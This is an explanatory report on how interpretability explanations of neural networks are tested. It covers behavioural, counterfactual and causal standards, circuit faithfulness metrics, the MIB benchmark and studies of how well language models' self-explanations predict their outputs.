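# Behavioural, counterfactual and causal tests of interpretability explanations

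## What an interpretability explanation claims and three ways to test it

Interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to explain how neural networks produce their outputs. A neural network is a long calculation. Training sets the numbers in it, called weights, so that the outputs suit some task. Anyone who has the weights can work out every step for any input. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) remark in *Causal Abstraction* that, in an obvious sense, researchers already know all the low-level causal facts about such a model. But researchers still lack an account of the calculation that a person can follow.

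An interpretability explanation is an attempt to account for how a network produces its outputs. It leaves out nearly everything the network does, so researchers have to check that what remains is true of the network. They can compare the explanation with the network's outputs. They can edit the input and see whether the explanation predicts the new output. They can also change some of the numbers inside the network and see whether the explanation predicts the resulting output.

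### Networks and mechanisms

The first layer of a network turns the input $x$ into a list of numbers, each later layer turns the previous list into a new one, and the last list is the output. In symbols, $a^{(0)} = x$ and $a^{(l)} = f^{(l)}(a^{(l-1)})$, where $f^{(l)}$ is the calculation in layer $l$. The parts of a network are called components, and the numbers a component produces while processing an input are its activations. The smallest component is the neuron, which holds a single number. Language models also contain attention heads, which carry information from one position in a text to another. Ablating a component means removing its contribution by replacing its activation with zero, an average, or a value from another input.

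A mechanistic explanation has two parts, which *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) calls the "what" and the "where". The "what" is an algorithm simpler than the network, and the "where" is which parts of the network carry out each step. In the paper's example of a vision model that recognises rectangles, some components detect edges, others detect right angles, and a last one checks that there are four right angles. The "where" consists of a circuit, which is a subset of the network's components and connections, and an alignment map, which is a function that translates activations into the algorithm's variables, for instance by counting any activation above some threshold as "right angle present".

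The function XOR ("exclusive or") is a much smaller example that is easier to check by hand. It takes two inputs $a$ and $b$, each 0 or 1, and gives 1 when exactly one of them is 1. More than one algorithm can compute it. The *not-both* algorithm, (a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b), checks whether at least one input is 1 but not both. The *one-alone* algorithm, (a AND NOT b) OR (NOT a AND b), checks whether $a$ alone is 1 or $b$ alone is 1.

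| Input (a, b) | a OR b | a AND b | Not-both output | a AND NOT b | NOT a AND b | One-alone output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The output columns match on every row, but the columns for the intermediate steps do not. Someone who trains a small network on XOR and proposes not-both as the explanation must still say where in the network each step is computed. Méloux and colleagues trained a network of this kind, with two hidden layers of three neurons each. In one explanation that fits it, the third neuron of the first hidden layer computes "a OR b" and the second neuron of the same layer computes "NOT (a AND b)".

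### Convincing explanations and accurate ones

An explanation of a network can persuade people and still be false. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to humans, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning process. A text generator attached to a model and trained on explanations that people wrote will tend to produce plausible explanations, but nothing in this setup makes them faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg worry about a judge who reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's real reasons. In that setting, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case.

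An explanation can also be useful without being accurate. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights the words supposedly behind each answer, but in fact highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights, so they make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers.

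They conclude that human judgement of an explanation's quality should play no part in measuring faithfulness, because if people could tell whether an explanation matched the model, they would not need the explanation. That seems right when people are asked whether an explanation looks good. The argument is weaker when they are asked to use the explanation to predict what the model will do, because their predictions can be checked against the model's output.

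Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree, because any explanation is an approximation and will fail to match the model on some input. They prefer to ask how faithful an explanation is, for which model, and on which inputs. Researchers have not agreed on how to measure this. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, since each available measure is a proxy with its own assumptions and results can vary across tasks and models. A claim that an explanation is faithful is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which measure was used.

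Jacovi and Goldberg found that many evaluations rely on what they call the Model Assumption, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. They report this assumption without endorsing it. Models that reason identically do produce identical outputs, so an explanation whose outputs differ from the model's must be wrong somewhere. The converse is false, because different algorithms can compute the same function. For example, one algorithm for XOR checks that at least one input is true but not both, while another checks whether either input is true alone.

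Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, build this difference into the vocabulary. An explanation has *behavioural faithfulness* when it and the model produce the same outputs. It has *explanatory faithfulness* to the extent that its steps match the model's internal mechanisms. More exactly, over a given distribution of inputs, the intermediate activations that the explanation gives for each layer must closely match the model's own. Not-both and one-alone are equally good behaviourally on any network that computes XOR, and their explanatory faithfulness can differ. (The definition compares activations with activations, while these algorithms deal in 0s and 1s, so in practice it needs an alignment map as well.)

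Explanatory faithfulness assumes that there is a fact about the network for the explanation to match. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call it the "ur-explanation", the ideal account of the model's behaviour in terms of the structures it learned, and they hold that it is unique. They adapt a well-known argument from the philosophy of science: if a theory keeps making successful new predictions, it would take a miracle for the theory to be far from the truth. Likewise, if an explanation successfully predicts a network's activations layer by layer, and those activations behave as representations when researchers intervene on them, the explanation is probably close to the real mechanism. The argument needs this evidence from internal activations, because an explanation can predict outputs perfectly without matching the mechanism, as one-alone does for a not-both network.

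### The three standards

The three standards differ in what an explanation has to predict. Below, $M(x)$ is the model's output on input $x$ and $E(x)$ is the output the explanation predicts.

**Behavioural.** An explanation $E$ meets the behavioural standard if it gives the same output as the model $M$ for every input $x$ in a stated set, so that $E(x) = M(x)$. An XOR network has only four possible inputs. The not-both and one-alone explanations both match the network on all four, so no input can separate them.

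**Counterfactual.** An explanation meets the counterfactual standard if it predicts the model's output $M(x')$ when someone edits an input $x$ to $x'$ and leaves the internals alone. Editing an XOR input always produces another of the same four inputs, so both algorithms pass again. The standard is harder to meet for explanations of single decisions. Suppose the network outputs 1 on (1, 0) and someone explains, "because $a$ is 1". This is consistent with the output, but it also suggests that the output will stay at 1 if $b$ changes to 1, and the network then outputs 0. "Because the inputs differ" correctly predicts the 0, although it doesn't describe the steps in between either.

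**Causal.** An explanation meets the causal standard if it predicts the outputs when someone changes activity inside the network. This is where the two algorithms part. Run each of them on (0, 0), but give its first intermediate step the value that the step has on (1, 1):

- In not-both, the first step is "a OR b". Its value on (1, 1) is 1. The second step, "a AND b", keeps its value of 0 from the input (0, 0), so the output becomes 1.
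- In one-alone, the first step is "a AND NOT b". Its value on (1, 1) is 0, the same as on (0, 0). Nothing changes and the output remains 0.

To put the question to a network, a researcher runs it on (1, 1) and records the activation of the neuron that the explanation assigns to the first step. They then run the network on (0, 0), overwrite that neuron with the recorded value, and read the output. Let $h$ be the neuron and $z$ the matching step of the algorithm, and write $h(x')$ and $z(x')$ for their values on the input $x'$. The explanation passes this trial if

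$$M_{h \leftarrow h(x')}(x) = E_{z \leftarrow z(x')}(x),$$

where the arrow means "forced to take the value". Researchers call this paired swap an interchange intervention.

Some swaps don't distinguish not-both from one-alone. There are sixteen ways to pick an input to run and an input to copy from, counting an input paired with itself, and in ten of them not-both and one-alone still give the same output. For example, copying the first step from (1, 0) into a run on (0, 0) gives 1 in both.

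An explanation's claim about where each step happens matters as much as its claim about the algorithm. If both explanations assign their first step to the same neuron, the swap from (1, 1) to (0, 0) must refute at least one of them. If they name different neurons, their predictions about those neurons can both be correct. This could happen in practice, since Méloux and colleagues counted more than 45,000 explanations of one small XOR network that met the field's usual criteria. A failed swap is also ambiguous, because the explanation may have the wrong algorithm or may put the right one in the wrong place.

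The behavioural and causal standards are easy to confuse because a circuit does not run by itself, so researchers often have to intervene on a network just to find out what a part of it outputs. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, describe circuit faithfulness as the degree to which a circuit replicates the full model's performance. Researchers measure it by ablating portions of the model's computation, which is an intervention on the internals, but they are testing the behavioural claim that the circuit's outputs match the model's. Not-both and one-alone could each explain such a circuit, and a perfect score would not favour either. It makes more sense to sort tests by the claim they bear on than by the tools they use. Reber, Garbacea and Veitch (2023), in *What's Your Use Case?*, similarly break the goal of a mechanistic account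 into separate claims and require a distinct evaluation method for each.

### What "counterfactual" means

The word "counterfactual" is confusing because interpretability researchers use it for several different things. Some mean an edited input, as in the definition above, while others mean a swap of activations between two runs. Méloux and colleagues call that swap a "counterfactual intervention", and the benchmark *MIB* (2025) provides "counterfactual inputs" for such swaps. The conference abstract of *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* uses the word to mean "predictions of behaviour on unseen examples".

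The strictest use comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who arranged causal questions on a ladder with three rungs. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) labels them seeing, doing and imagining:

1. *Association* concerns what one can learn by watching, written $P(y \mid x)$. What does a symptom tell us about a disease?
2. *Intervention* concerns what happens when one acts, written $P(y \mid do(x))$. If I take aspirin, will my headache go?
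3. *Counterfactual*, in Pearl's sense, concerns what would have happened in a case that has already gone some other way, written $P(y_x \mid x', y')$. I took no aspirin and my head still hurts; would it have stopped hurting if I had taken one?

Answers to questions on a lower rung do not in general determine the answers on a higher one. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) cites a proof that this holds for almost all causal models, and discusses finite, deterministic models that produce identical observations but differ under intervention. The two XOR algorithms are such a pair.

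*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) places interpretability methods on this ladder. It puts both prompt editing and activation patching, which copies a component's activation from one run into another, on the second rung. By this classification, the counterfactual and causal standards are on the same rung and differ in what the experimenter changes.

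Joshi and colleagues give an example of a third-rung question. A model has completed "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and we ask what it would have written in that same run if layer 5 had held the activation it has for "The Colosseum is in". Pearl's method is to infer the background circumstances of the actual run, make the change, and recompute with those circumstances held fixed. Joshi and colleagues argue that patching performs only the second step, so most "counterfactual" claims in interpretability are second-rung claims in counterfactual language.

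This objection seems too strong for a network without randomness. The input and the weights determine every activation, so there are no hidden circumstances to infer, and we can answer the question about a particular run by rerunning the same input with one activation changed. The difficulty returns when the claim is about something more abstract than activations, such as a variable for "location", because someone then has to specify which activations carry it and what else stays the same.

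In this report, "counterfactual" refers only to edited inputs. Copying an activation from one run to another counts as a causal test. Pearl uses "counterfactual" differently, for the top rung of his ladder of causation.

In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues took 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and compared the rung each claim's wording suggests with the rung its method reaches. "Mediates" suggests the second rung, and "encodes" or "the circuit" suggests the third. Language models graded the claims, with some human checks. About 53 per cent of the claims had wording that suggested a higher rung than their method reached, or 47 per cent when the researchers excused phrases that may be convention. The figure doesn't measure how many findings are wrong. It measures how strongly a hurried reader could take a sentence, because the graders treated "may encode" as "encodes".

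## The behavioural standard: reproducing the model's outputs

The simplest way to test an explanation is to compare its outputs with the model's. If the explanation is an algorithm that someone can run, such as not-both or one-alone for XOR, a researcher gives it and the model the same $n$ inputs and counts how often they agree:

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[E(x_i) = M(x_i)],$$

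where the bracketed term is 1 when the two outputs match and 0 when they don't.

There is a good case for testing only whether an explanation reproduces the model's outputs. The researcher needs no alignment map and doesn't have to decide what any activation represents. The test also takes little compute. Scoring a circuit takes one run of the modified model per prompt, while changing the 1,024 attention heads of the language model Llama-3.1-8B one at a time takes 1,024. People can understand the resulting score without knowing anything about the network. And an explanation that gets the outputs wrong is wrong somewhere, even if its account of the internals looks good.

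Output scores also let researchers compare explanations built from different units, which seems hard to do by inspection alone. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) built some circuits from individual neurons and others from the features of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite activations as combinations of a few features from a long list. The task was to choose a verb that agrees with its subject, and they scored both kinds of circuit on the model's outputs. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 neurons were enough for a near-perfect score, and the neuron circuits were about as small as the feature circuits. Many researchers had preferred features because they believed that individual neurons made poor building blocks for circuits.

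### Scoring a circuit

A circuit can't run without the rest of the network, so researchers run the whole model and ablate everything outside the circuit. The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a task, which in practice means a set of prompts with known right answers.
2. Choose a metric $m$. A common one is the logit difference. A logit is the score a language model gives to a possible next word, and the logit difference is the right answer's score minus a particular wrong answer's score.
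3. Run the full model and average the metric over the prompts, which gives $m(M)$.
4. Ablate every component and average again, which gives $m(\varnothing)$.
5. Ablate only the components outside the circuit $C$, which gives $m(C)$.

The normalised faithfulness score is then

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

Suppose the average logit difference is 4.0 for the full model, 0.5 for the fully ablated model and 3.3 for the circuit. The score is (3.3 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 2.8 / 3.5 = 0.8, so the circuit recovers 80 per cent of the logit difference that ablation removed. The score depends heavily on the baseline. If the fully ablated model's logit difference were 3.0, the same circuit would score only 0.3. The score can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1. It is negative when the circuit's logit difference is smaller than the fully ablated model's, and above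 1 when it is larger than the full model's.

Researchers often run the reverse test too, ablating only the circuit. Arora, Wu and colleagues put the result into the same formula and call the score completeness, so a perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, confusingly, a completeness of 0. If the model still reached a logit difference of 2.6 without the circuit, the circuit's completeness would be 2.1 / 3.5 = 0.6. The model could then do much of the task without the components identified as responsible for it.

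### The indirect object identification circuit

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes the most studied circuit in a language model. The circuit is meant to explain how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification. Most earlier work had either explained simple behaviours in small models or described complicated behaviours without much detail.

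Their explanation is a circuit of 26 attention heads in seven classes that carry out a three-step algorithm: find the names in the sentence, discard any name that appears twice, and output the remaining name. They judged it by three criteria. Faithfulness means the circuit performs the task about as well as the model. Completeness means the circuit leaves out nothing the model uses for the task, and minimality means it contains nothing superfluous.

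To measure faithfulness, they replaced the activations outside the circuit with averages over prompts that mention three different names. In such prompts no name appears twice, so the averages carry information about the sentence but none about which name to discard. The circuit kept 87 per cent of the model's logit difference. (This was the plain ratio of the two differences, without subtracting a baseline.)

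Wang and colleagues reported that their criteria supported the explanation but also revealed gaps in it. One complication was that when they ablated the heads that copy the right name to the output, backup heads in GPT-2 became active and copied it instead. So a circuit can reproduce a behaviour well even though the model could produce that behaviour without large parts of the circuit.

### Six choices behind every score

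The figure of 87 per cent depends on how the researchers did the ablation. Miller and colleagues list six choices that together define an ablation method:

| Choice | Common options |
|---|---|
| Granularity | Whole layers, attention heads, single neurons, learned features |
| Component type | Nodes (a component's whole output), edges (the connection between two components), or complete paths from input to output |
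| Replacement value | Zero, random noise, an average, or the value from another input |
| Token positions | Every position in the text, or only particular ones |
| Direction | Run the normal prompt and destroy information, or run an altered prompt and restore information |
| Set ablated | The circuit, or everything outside it |

They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same six choices. Then they varied the choices on the indirect object identification circuit. Ablating edges gave much higher scores than ablating nodes. Replacing activations with values from another input gave lower scores than replacing them with averages, and ablating at every token position gave lower scores than respecting the positions that the circuit specifies. Wang and colleagues had described their circuit as a set of edges at particular positions, so ablating at that level fits their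 hypothesis best. Doing so gave a median score well over 100 per cent. The circuit also scored higher when the average came from a larger set of prompts, and higher on sentences where the answer is the second name than where it is the first.

The score also depends on whether the averaging comes before or after the percentage is taken. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences first, then took the circuit's average as a percentage of the model's. Suppose the model's differences on two prompts are 4.0 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3.0 and 1.0. Averaging first gives 2.0 / 2.25, or 89 per cent. Taking the percentage for each prompt gives 75 and 200, which average to 137.5 per cent. Miller and colleagues found that the per-prompt method also gave the higher score on the real data.

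Scores also varied widely between individual prompts. The middle half spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of per cent. These outliers may reflect the formula more than the circuit, because the percentage becomes very large when the model's own logit difference is close to zero. The circuit matched the model on average but not on many single prompts. This is arguably worse for the explanation than the disagreement between ablation methods, since the three-step algorithm is supposed to describe what happens on each sentence.

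Whether another circuit worked depended on the replacement values. This circuit covers how the language model Pythia 2.8B recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. When Miller and colleagues set every component to its average, the model was right about a third of the time, the rate expected by chance. When they used values from a prompt about another athlete, the model was never right, because the other athlete always played a different sport. The circuit also scored zero with these values, although it did far better with averages. Miller and colleagues don't fault the circuit's discoverers for this, since they only wanted to find where the recall happens.

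Different ablation methods can require different circuits without any of the methods being faulty. Miller and colleagues also studied tiny networks that a compiler had built from known programs. One of these networks calculates, at each position in a text, the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One of its edges carries only information about position, which is the same for every input. Replacing that edge's value with its value from another input changes nothing, so the edge can be left out of the circuit, but replacing it with zero destroys the position information, so under zero ablation the edge must be included. Three automatic methods for finding circuits had seemed to fail on these networks because researchers had compared their results with the circuit that zero ablation requires. All three perfectly recovered the circuit defined by using values from other inputs.

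A circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2 has to include whatever leads the model to predict a name if the researcher ablates with zeros, but not if they ablate with averages. The choice of ablation method slightly changes the task the circuit has to perform. Miller and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers test a circuit at the level at which they specify it, report the worst case as well as the average, and describe exactly what they did.

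Later work has followed this advice unevenly. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tests circuits on kinds of prompt other than those used to find them. One circuit found on sentences with two people scored 0.07 on such sentences and −0.62 on sentences with three. Another, found on sentences where the answer is the first name, scored −0.12 on those sentences and 0.20 on sentences where the answer is the second name. *IBCircuit* (2026) still grades a method partly by how much its circuit overlaps with the accepted one. Miller and colleagues had warned that this comparison can mislead if the two circuits come from different ablation methods. *S^3martCirc* (2026) evaluates circuits by masking the circuit, so its scores aren't comparable with those from masking everything else.

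### The MIB benchmark

The circuit track of *MIB* deals with the problem by fixing the choices for all entrants. Entrants submit circuits, and the organisers score them on prompts the entrants can't see, replacing each ablated component with its value from a matching altered prompt. It covers four language models, and its tasks are indirect object identification, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions and school science questions.

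Entrants provide circuits of nine sizes, from 0.1 to 50 per cent of the network, and the organisers plot the faithfulness score $f$ against the size $k$. They summarise the curve in two ways:

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(k)|\,dk.$$

CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is the area under the curve, and higher is better. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, is the area between the curve and 1, and lower is better. In *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) suggest using CPR to find components that make the model perform well, and CMD to explain what the model does, including undesirable behaviour. Circuits that matched the model at every size would have a CPR of 1 and a CMD of 0. Randomly chosen circuits typically score about 0.25 and 0.75, respectively.

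The shared task drew eight circuit methods from three teams. On indirect object identification in GPT-2, several of them reached a CMD of 0.02, which leaves almost no room for improvement. The best CPR was 2.43, from an entry that averaged the scores of four existing methods. The results also list a CMD of 0.03 for that entry. An area of 2.43 under the curve implies a distance of at least 1.43, so the two scores must come from different circuits, and the circuits that most favour the right answer are evidently not the ones that best match the model.

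This gap has since widened. *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) ranks all of a network's components by repeatedly picking a random number of them to keep, replacing the rest, and adjusting the ranking so that the kept ones do the task better. The method took first place on the official leaderboard with an average CPR of 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up. But a circuit that imitated the model perfectly would score 1. A circuit can score far higher by leaving out components that push towards the wrong answer, which improves its performance on the task but makes it a less accurate description of the model.

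Arora, Acharya and colleagues themselves point out that, in CPR, scores far above 1 at some sizes can cancel out scores below 1 at others. Circuits that score 2 over half the range and 0 over the other half have a CPR of 1, the same as perfect circuits, although their CMD is 1 rather than 0. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) rescored circuits that the Matryoshka team had released, using the benchmark's public prompts and twelve combinations of model and task. They summed 1 − CMD across the combinations, for a perfect total of 12. The Matryoshka circuits scored 1.0 and circuits from their own method scored 9.1. The Matryoshka circuits did have the advantage of recovering the behaviour at smaller sizes.

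Another weakness of CPR and CMD is that they give as much weight to growing a circuit from 1 to 2 per cent of the network as to growing it from 50 to 51 per cent, where almost any selection already works. Both teams therefore propose averaging over the logarithm of the size, so that small circuits count for more. This can change which circuits score higher. Vaidyanathan and colleagues compare two series of circuits. The first recovers the behaviour from the smallest sizes onward, while the second stays at zero until about 1 per cent of the network and then overshoots. The second scores higher on CPR (1.01 to 0.94), but the first scores higher when size is logarithmic (0.76 to 0.59).

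They also measure how removing a circuit affects other tasks. In Qwen3-1.7B, removing the circuits found by one standard method disabled the intended task about as well as removing those found by any rival method on four of five tasks. On three of the five, though, removal did more damage on average to the other tasks than to the intended one, at least by the summary score. Such circuits probably include components that many tasks use, which a faithfulness score would not have shown.

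### Loss recovered and replacement models

Researchers use a similar score when they replace part of a network instead of ablating it. They might run an activation through a sparse autoencoder and pass on the reconstruction, or swap a whole layer for a transcoder, which reads the layer's input and predicts its output through a few features at a time. Either way, they then check how well the modified model predicts text. The measure is the loss, a penalty that is lower when the model gives the actual next word a higher probability. With $L$ for the average loss,

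$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{replaced}}}{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{model}}}.$$

If the loss is 3.0 for the original model, 10.0 with the activation set to zero and 3.35 with the reconstruction, the replacement recovers 6.65 / 7.0, or 95 per cent. The figure is this high only because setting the activation to zero raises the loss so much. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) made a more informative comparison, with models trained using less computing power. When they put an autoencoder with 16 million features into OpenAI's GPT-4, the loss rose to that of a model trained with about a tenth of the computing power. An average over ordinary text also gives little weight to rare behaviours, which may be the ones a safety researcher most wants to explain.

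A replacement can match the outputs closely and still compute them differently. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, an informal note from the AI company Anthropic, gives a small example. The model takes a list of numbers and returns the absolute value of each, using two neurons per number:

$$y_i = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i),$$

where ReLU leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. A transcoder that learns from random inputs finds these same neurons. Olah then made one particular input, with 1 in the first three places and 0 everywhere else, appear in 5 per cent of the training data. The transcoder developed a feature that responds to that input and produces the whole answer at once. The model contains nothing of the kind.

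The extra feature appears because training favours transcoders that use few features at a time, and one memorised answer takes fewer features than three separate calculations. The transcoder's outputs are still nearly right on the training data. But slightly lowering the first number of the memorised input changes only the first output in the model, while in the transcoder the memorising feature changes the first three together.

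Olah could largely remove the feature by also training the transcoder to match how each of the layer's outputs responds to small changes in each input. He presents the results as preliminary and doubts that a perfect match is desirable in real networks, where features overlap. Other methods have similar problems. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a toy network with a known mechanism. Transcoders that span several layers turn its multi-step calculation into a sum of one-step shortcuts that matches the network's behaviour. A replication study, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, examines networks designed to have mostly zero weights so that they are easier to interpret. It presents evidence that even in these networks, circuits can explain task performance without reflecting the model's true computation.

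### Compact proofs

All of these scores come from samples of inputs. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, seek a guarantee that covers the whole input space. They trained small networks to output the largest number in a short list, so the behavioural explanation is $E(x) = \max(x)$. They then looked for proofs that the network agrees with this explanation on at least a stated share of all possible inputs.

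A researcher can always prove the exact share by running the network on every possible list, but the amount of computation grows quickly. Four numbers with 64 possible values each already make about 16.8 million lists. Understanding the mechanism can shorten the proof. If the network attends mostly to the largest number and then copies whatever it attends to, a researcher can work out from the weights how badly each step can go wrong, without running most of the lists. A good explanation should therefore allow a proof that is both short and tight, meaning that the guaranteed share is close to the true one.

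Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on 151 trained networks. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and more faithful understanding gave tighter guarantees. The main obstacle was noise, the many small, patternless contributions that an explanation leaves out. In a proof, the researcher has to assume that these contributions all take their worst possible values at once. With enough of them, the guarantee becomes useless, even if the network almost never makes mistakes in practice.

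In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024), Wu, Jaburi and colleagues applied the approach to networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. Their proofs ran about three times as fast as checking every case and guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 per cent of the networks. Explanations from earlier work gave no useful guarantee, so the method can distinguish between explanations that might look equally good on a sample of cases. But these networks are tiny, and the noise problem gets worse as networks grow.

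### What a high score establishes

A high faithfulness score means that the circuit's components are sufficient to recover most of the model's average performance on the tested prompts, with everything else set to the chosen replacement values. That is a good reason to look for the mechanism in that circuit, although other circuits may score just as well. CMD supports a stronger claim than CPR, because circuits can't improve their CMD by outperforming the model. A compact proof supports a stronger claim still, because it covers all inputs.

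None of the circuit scores tests the algorithm. Wang and colleagues' figure of 87 per cent depends on which attention heads are in the circuit and how they ablated the rest. The calculation doesn't use the algorithm's three steps, which are finding the names, discarding the repeated one and outputting the other. Someone could therefore describe the same 26 heads as doing something else and report the same 87 per cent.

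## The counterfactual standard: predicting the effect of changed inputs

A user asked the language model Gemma-3-27B to explain an animation script. The script contains a function, randomNum(max, min), that multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by "max", rounds down and adds "min". Gemma usually answers that randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 9, when the true range is 2 to 11. One explanation is that the names "max" and "min" mislead it. Researchers can't run this explanation as an algorithm, and it names no component they could ablate, but it does predict that renaming the parameters will stop the mistake. When Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) renamed them "a" and "b" in *Would this change your answer?*, the number of wrong responses fell from 26 out of 30 to 1.

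The main argument for the counterfactual standard is that researchers can measure what happens when they edit a prompt, even though they usually don't know the true cause of the model's behaviour and so can't check an explanation against it. The standard applies to explanations in any form, including ordinary English. Testers don't need the model's weights, so outsiders can test commercial models. The standard also fits what people usually want from an explanation, which is to know what the model will do in cases they haven't seen.

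### Precision and generality

Counterfactual simulatability is how well someone given an explanation can predict the model's outputs on edited inputs. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, defined two measures of it. A person reads a model's answer to an input $x$ together with the explanation $e$. For each edited input $x'$, they either make a prediction $h_e(x')$ or decide that the explanation doesn't settle the matter. If $C^*$ is the set of edited inputs on which they make a prediction, then

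$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{|C^*|}\sum_{x' \in C^*} \mathbf{1}[h_e(x') = M(x')],$$

$$\text{generality} = 1 - \text{average similarity between pairs of inputs in } C^*.$$

Precision is the share of predictions that come true. Generality is higher when the explanation covers a more varied set of inputs.

Suppose a model answers "yes" to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly. A tester tries five more questions:

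| Edited question | Prediction from the explanation | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Can sparrows fly? | Yes | Yes |
| Can parrots fly? | Yes | Yes |
| Can owls fly? | Yes | Yes |
| Can penguins fly? | Yes | No |
| Can bats fly? | None, since bats aren't birds | Yes |

The bat question is excluded, and three of the other four predictions are right, so the precision is 0.75. One way to measure the similarity of two questions is to ignore common words such as "can" and divide the number of words they share by the number of different words in both combined. "Sparrows fly" and "parrots fly" share one word out of three. The same is true of every other pair, so the generality is 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67.

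An explanation can be factually true and still fail this test. In a study by Chen and colleagues, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a BLT in Casablanca because Morocco is a mostly Muslim country where people don't often eat pork. A reader would expect the same answer about pork belly, but GPT-4 answered that pork belly is not hard to find there.

On yes/no questions that need several steps of reasoning, explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had a precision of between 77 and 84 per cent. Whether the model wrote its reasoning before or after the answer made no clear difference. When Chen and colleagues made a model justify the answer it had rejected, precision fell from 83 to 38 per cent, so the measure can at least detect very bad explanations. They also asked people to rate how plausible the explanations were, and these ratings had a correlation of about 0.01 with precision, compared with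 0.39 between different raters' scores. Training models to write explanations that people like may therefore not improve precision.

### How much an explanation adds

Precision alone doesn't show that the explanation helped. A predictor might have guessed most of the answers from the question and the model's first answer. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore had each predictor answer with and without the explanation, and divided the improvement by the largest improvement possible:

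$$\text{normalised gain} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}.$$

If accuracy rises from 70 to 79 per cent, the gain is 0.09 / 0.30, or 30 per cent. A negative gain means the explanations made the predictor less accurate.

They tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee will leave. The two questions in a pair came from real datasets and differed in at most two features. Each model explained its own answer to the first question, and five other models predicted its answer to the second. Every model's explanations improved these predictions, by 11 to 37 per cent. Hong and Roth make a similar comparison with both human users and language models in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), and also report positive results.

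A positive average can hide bad failures. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading when it leads all five predictors to the wrong answer. Explanations were highly misleading in about 15 per cent of cases for the smallest model and 6 to 9 per cent for commercial models.

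Variation in a model's answers from run to run also limits the gain. *From Plausible to Actionable*, a 2026 position paper, argues that existing faithfulness tests don't suit models' explanations of themselves, partly because they treat a single run as definitive. Mayne and colleagues estimated the effect of this variation by running two models repeatedly. For Qwen3-32B, a predictor that always gave the model's most likely answer would have reached a gain of 78 per cent, against the 36 per cent they measured. Randomness therefore explains less than half of the shortfall from 100 per cent.

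### The CHIVE experiments

These tests use tidy questions with a few possible answers. Karvonen and colleagues wanted to test explanations of the odd things models do in ordinary conversations, and built an automated system called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits) to find them. It has four steps:

1. *Sample.* The target model gives 30 responses to each prompt. Most of the prompts come from real users.
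2. *Screen.* An investigator, usually the model Claude Opus 4.6, reads the responses and looks for unexpected behaviour. It also writes a yes/no question that detects the behaviour in a single response.
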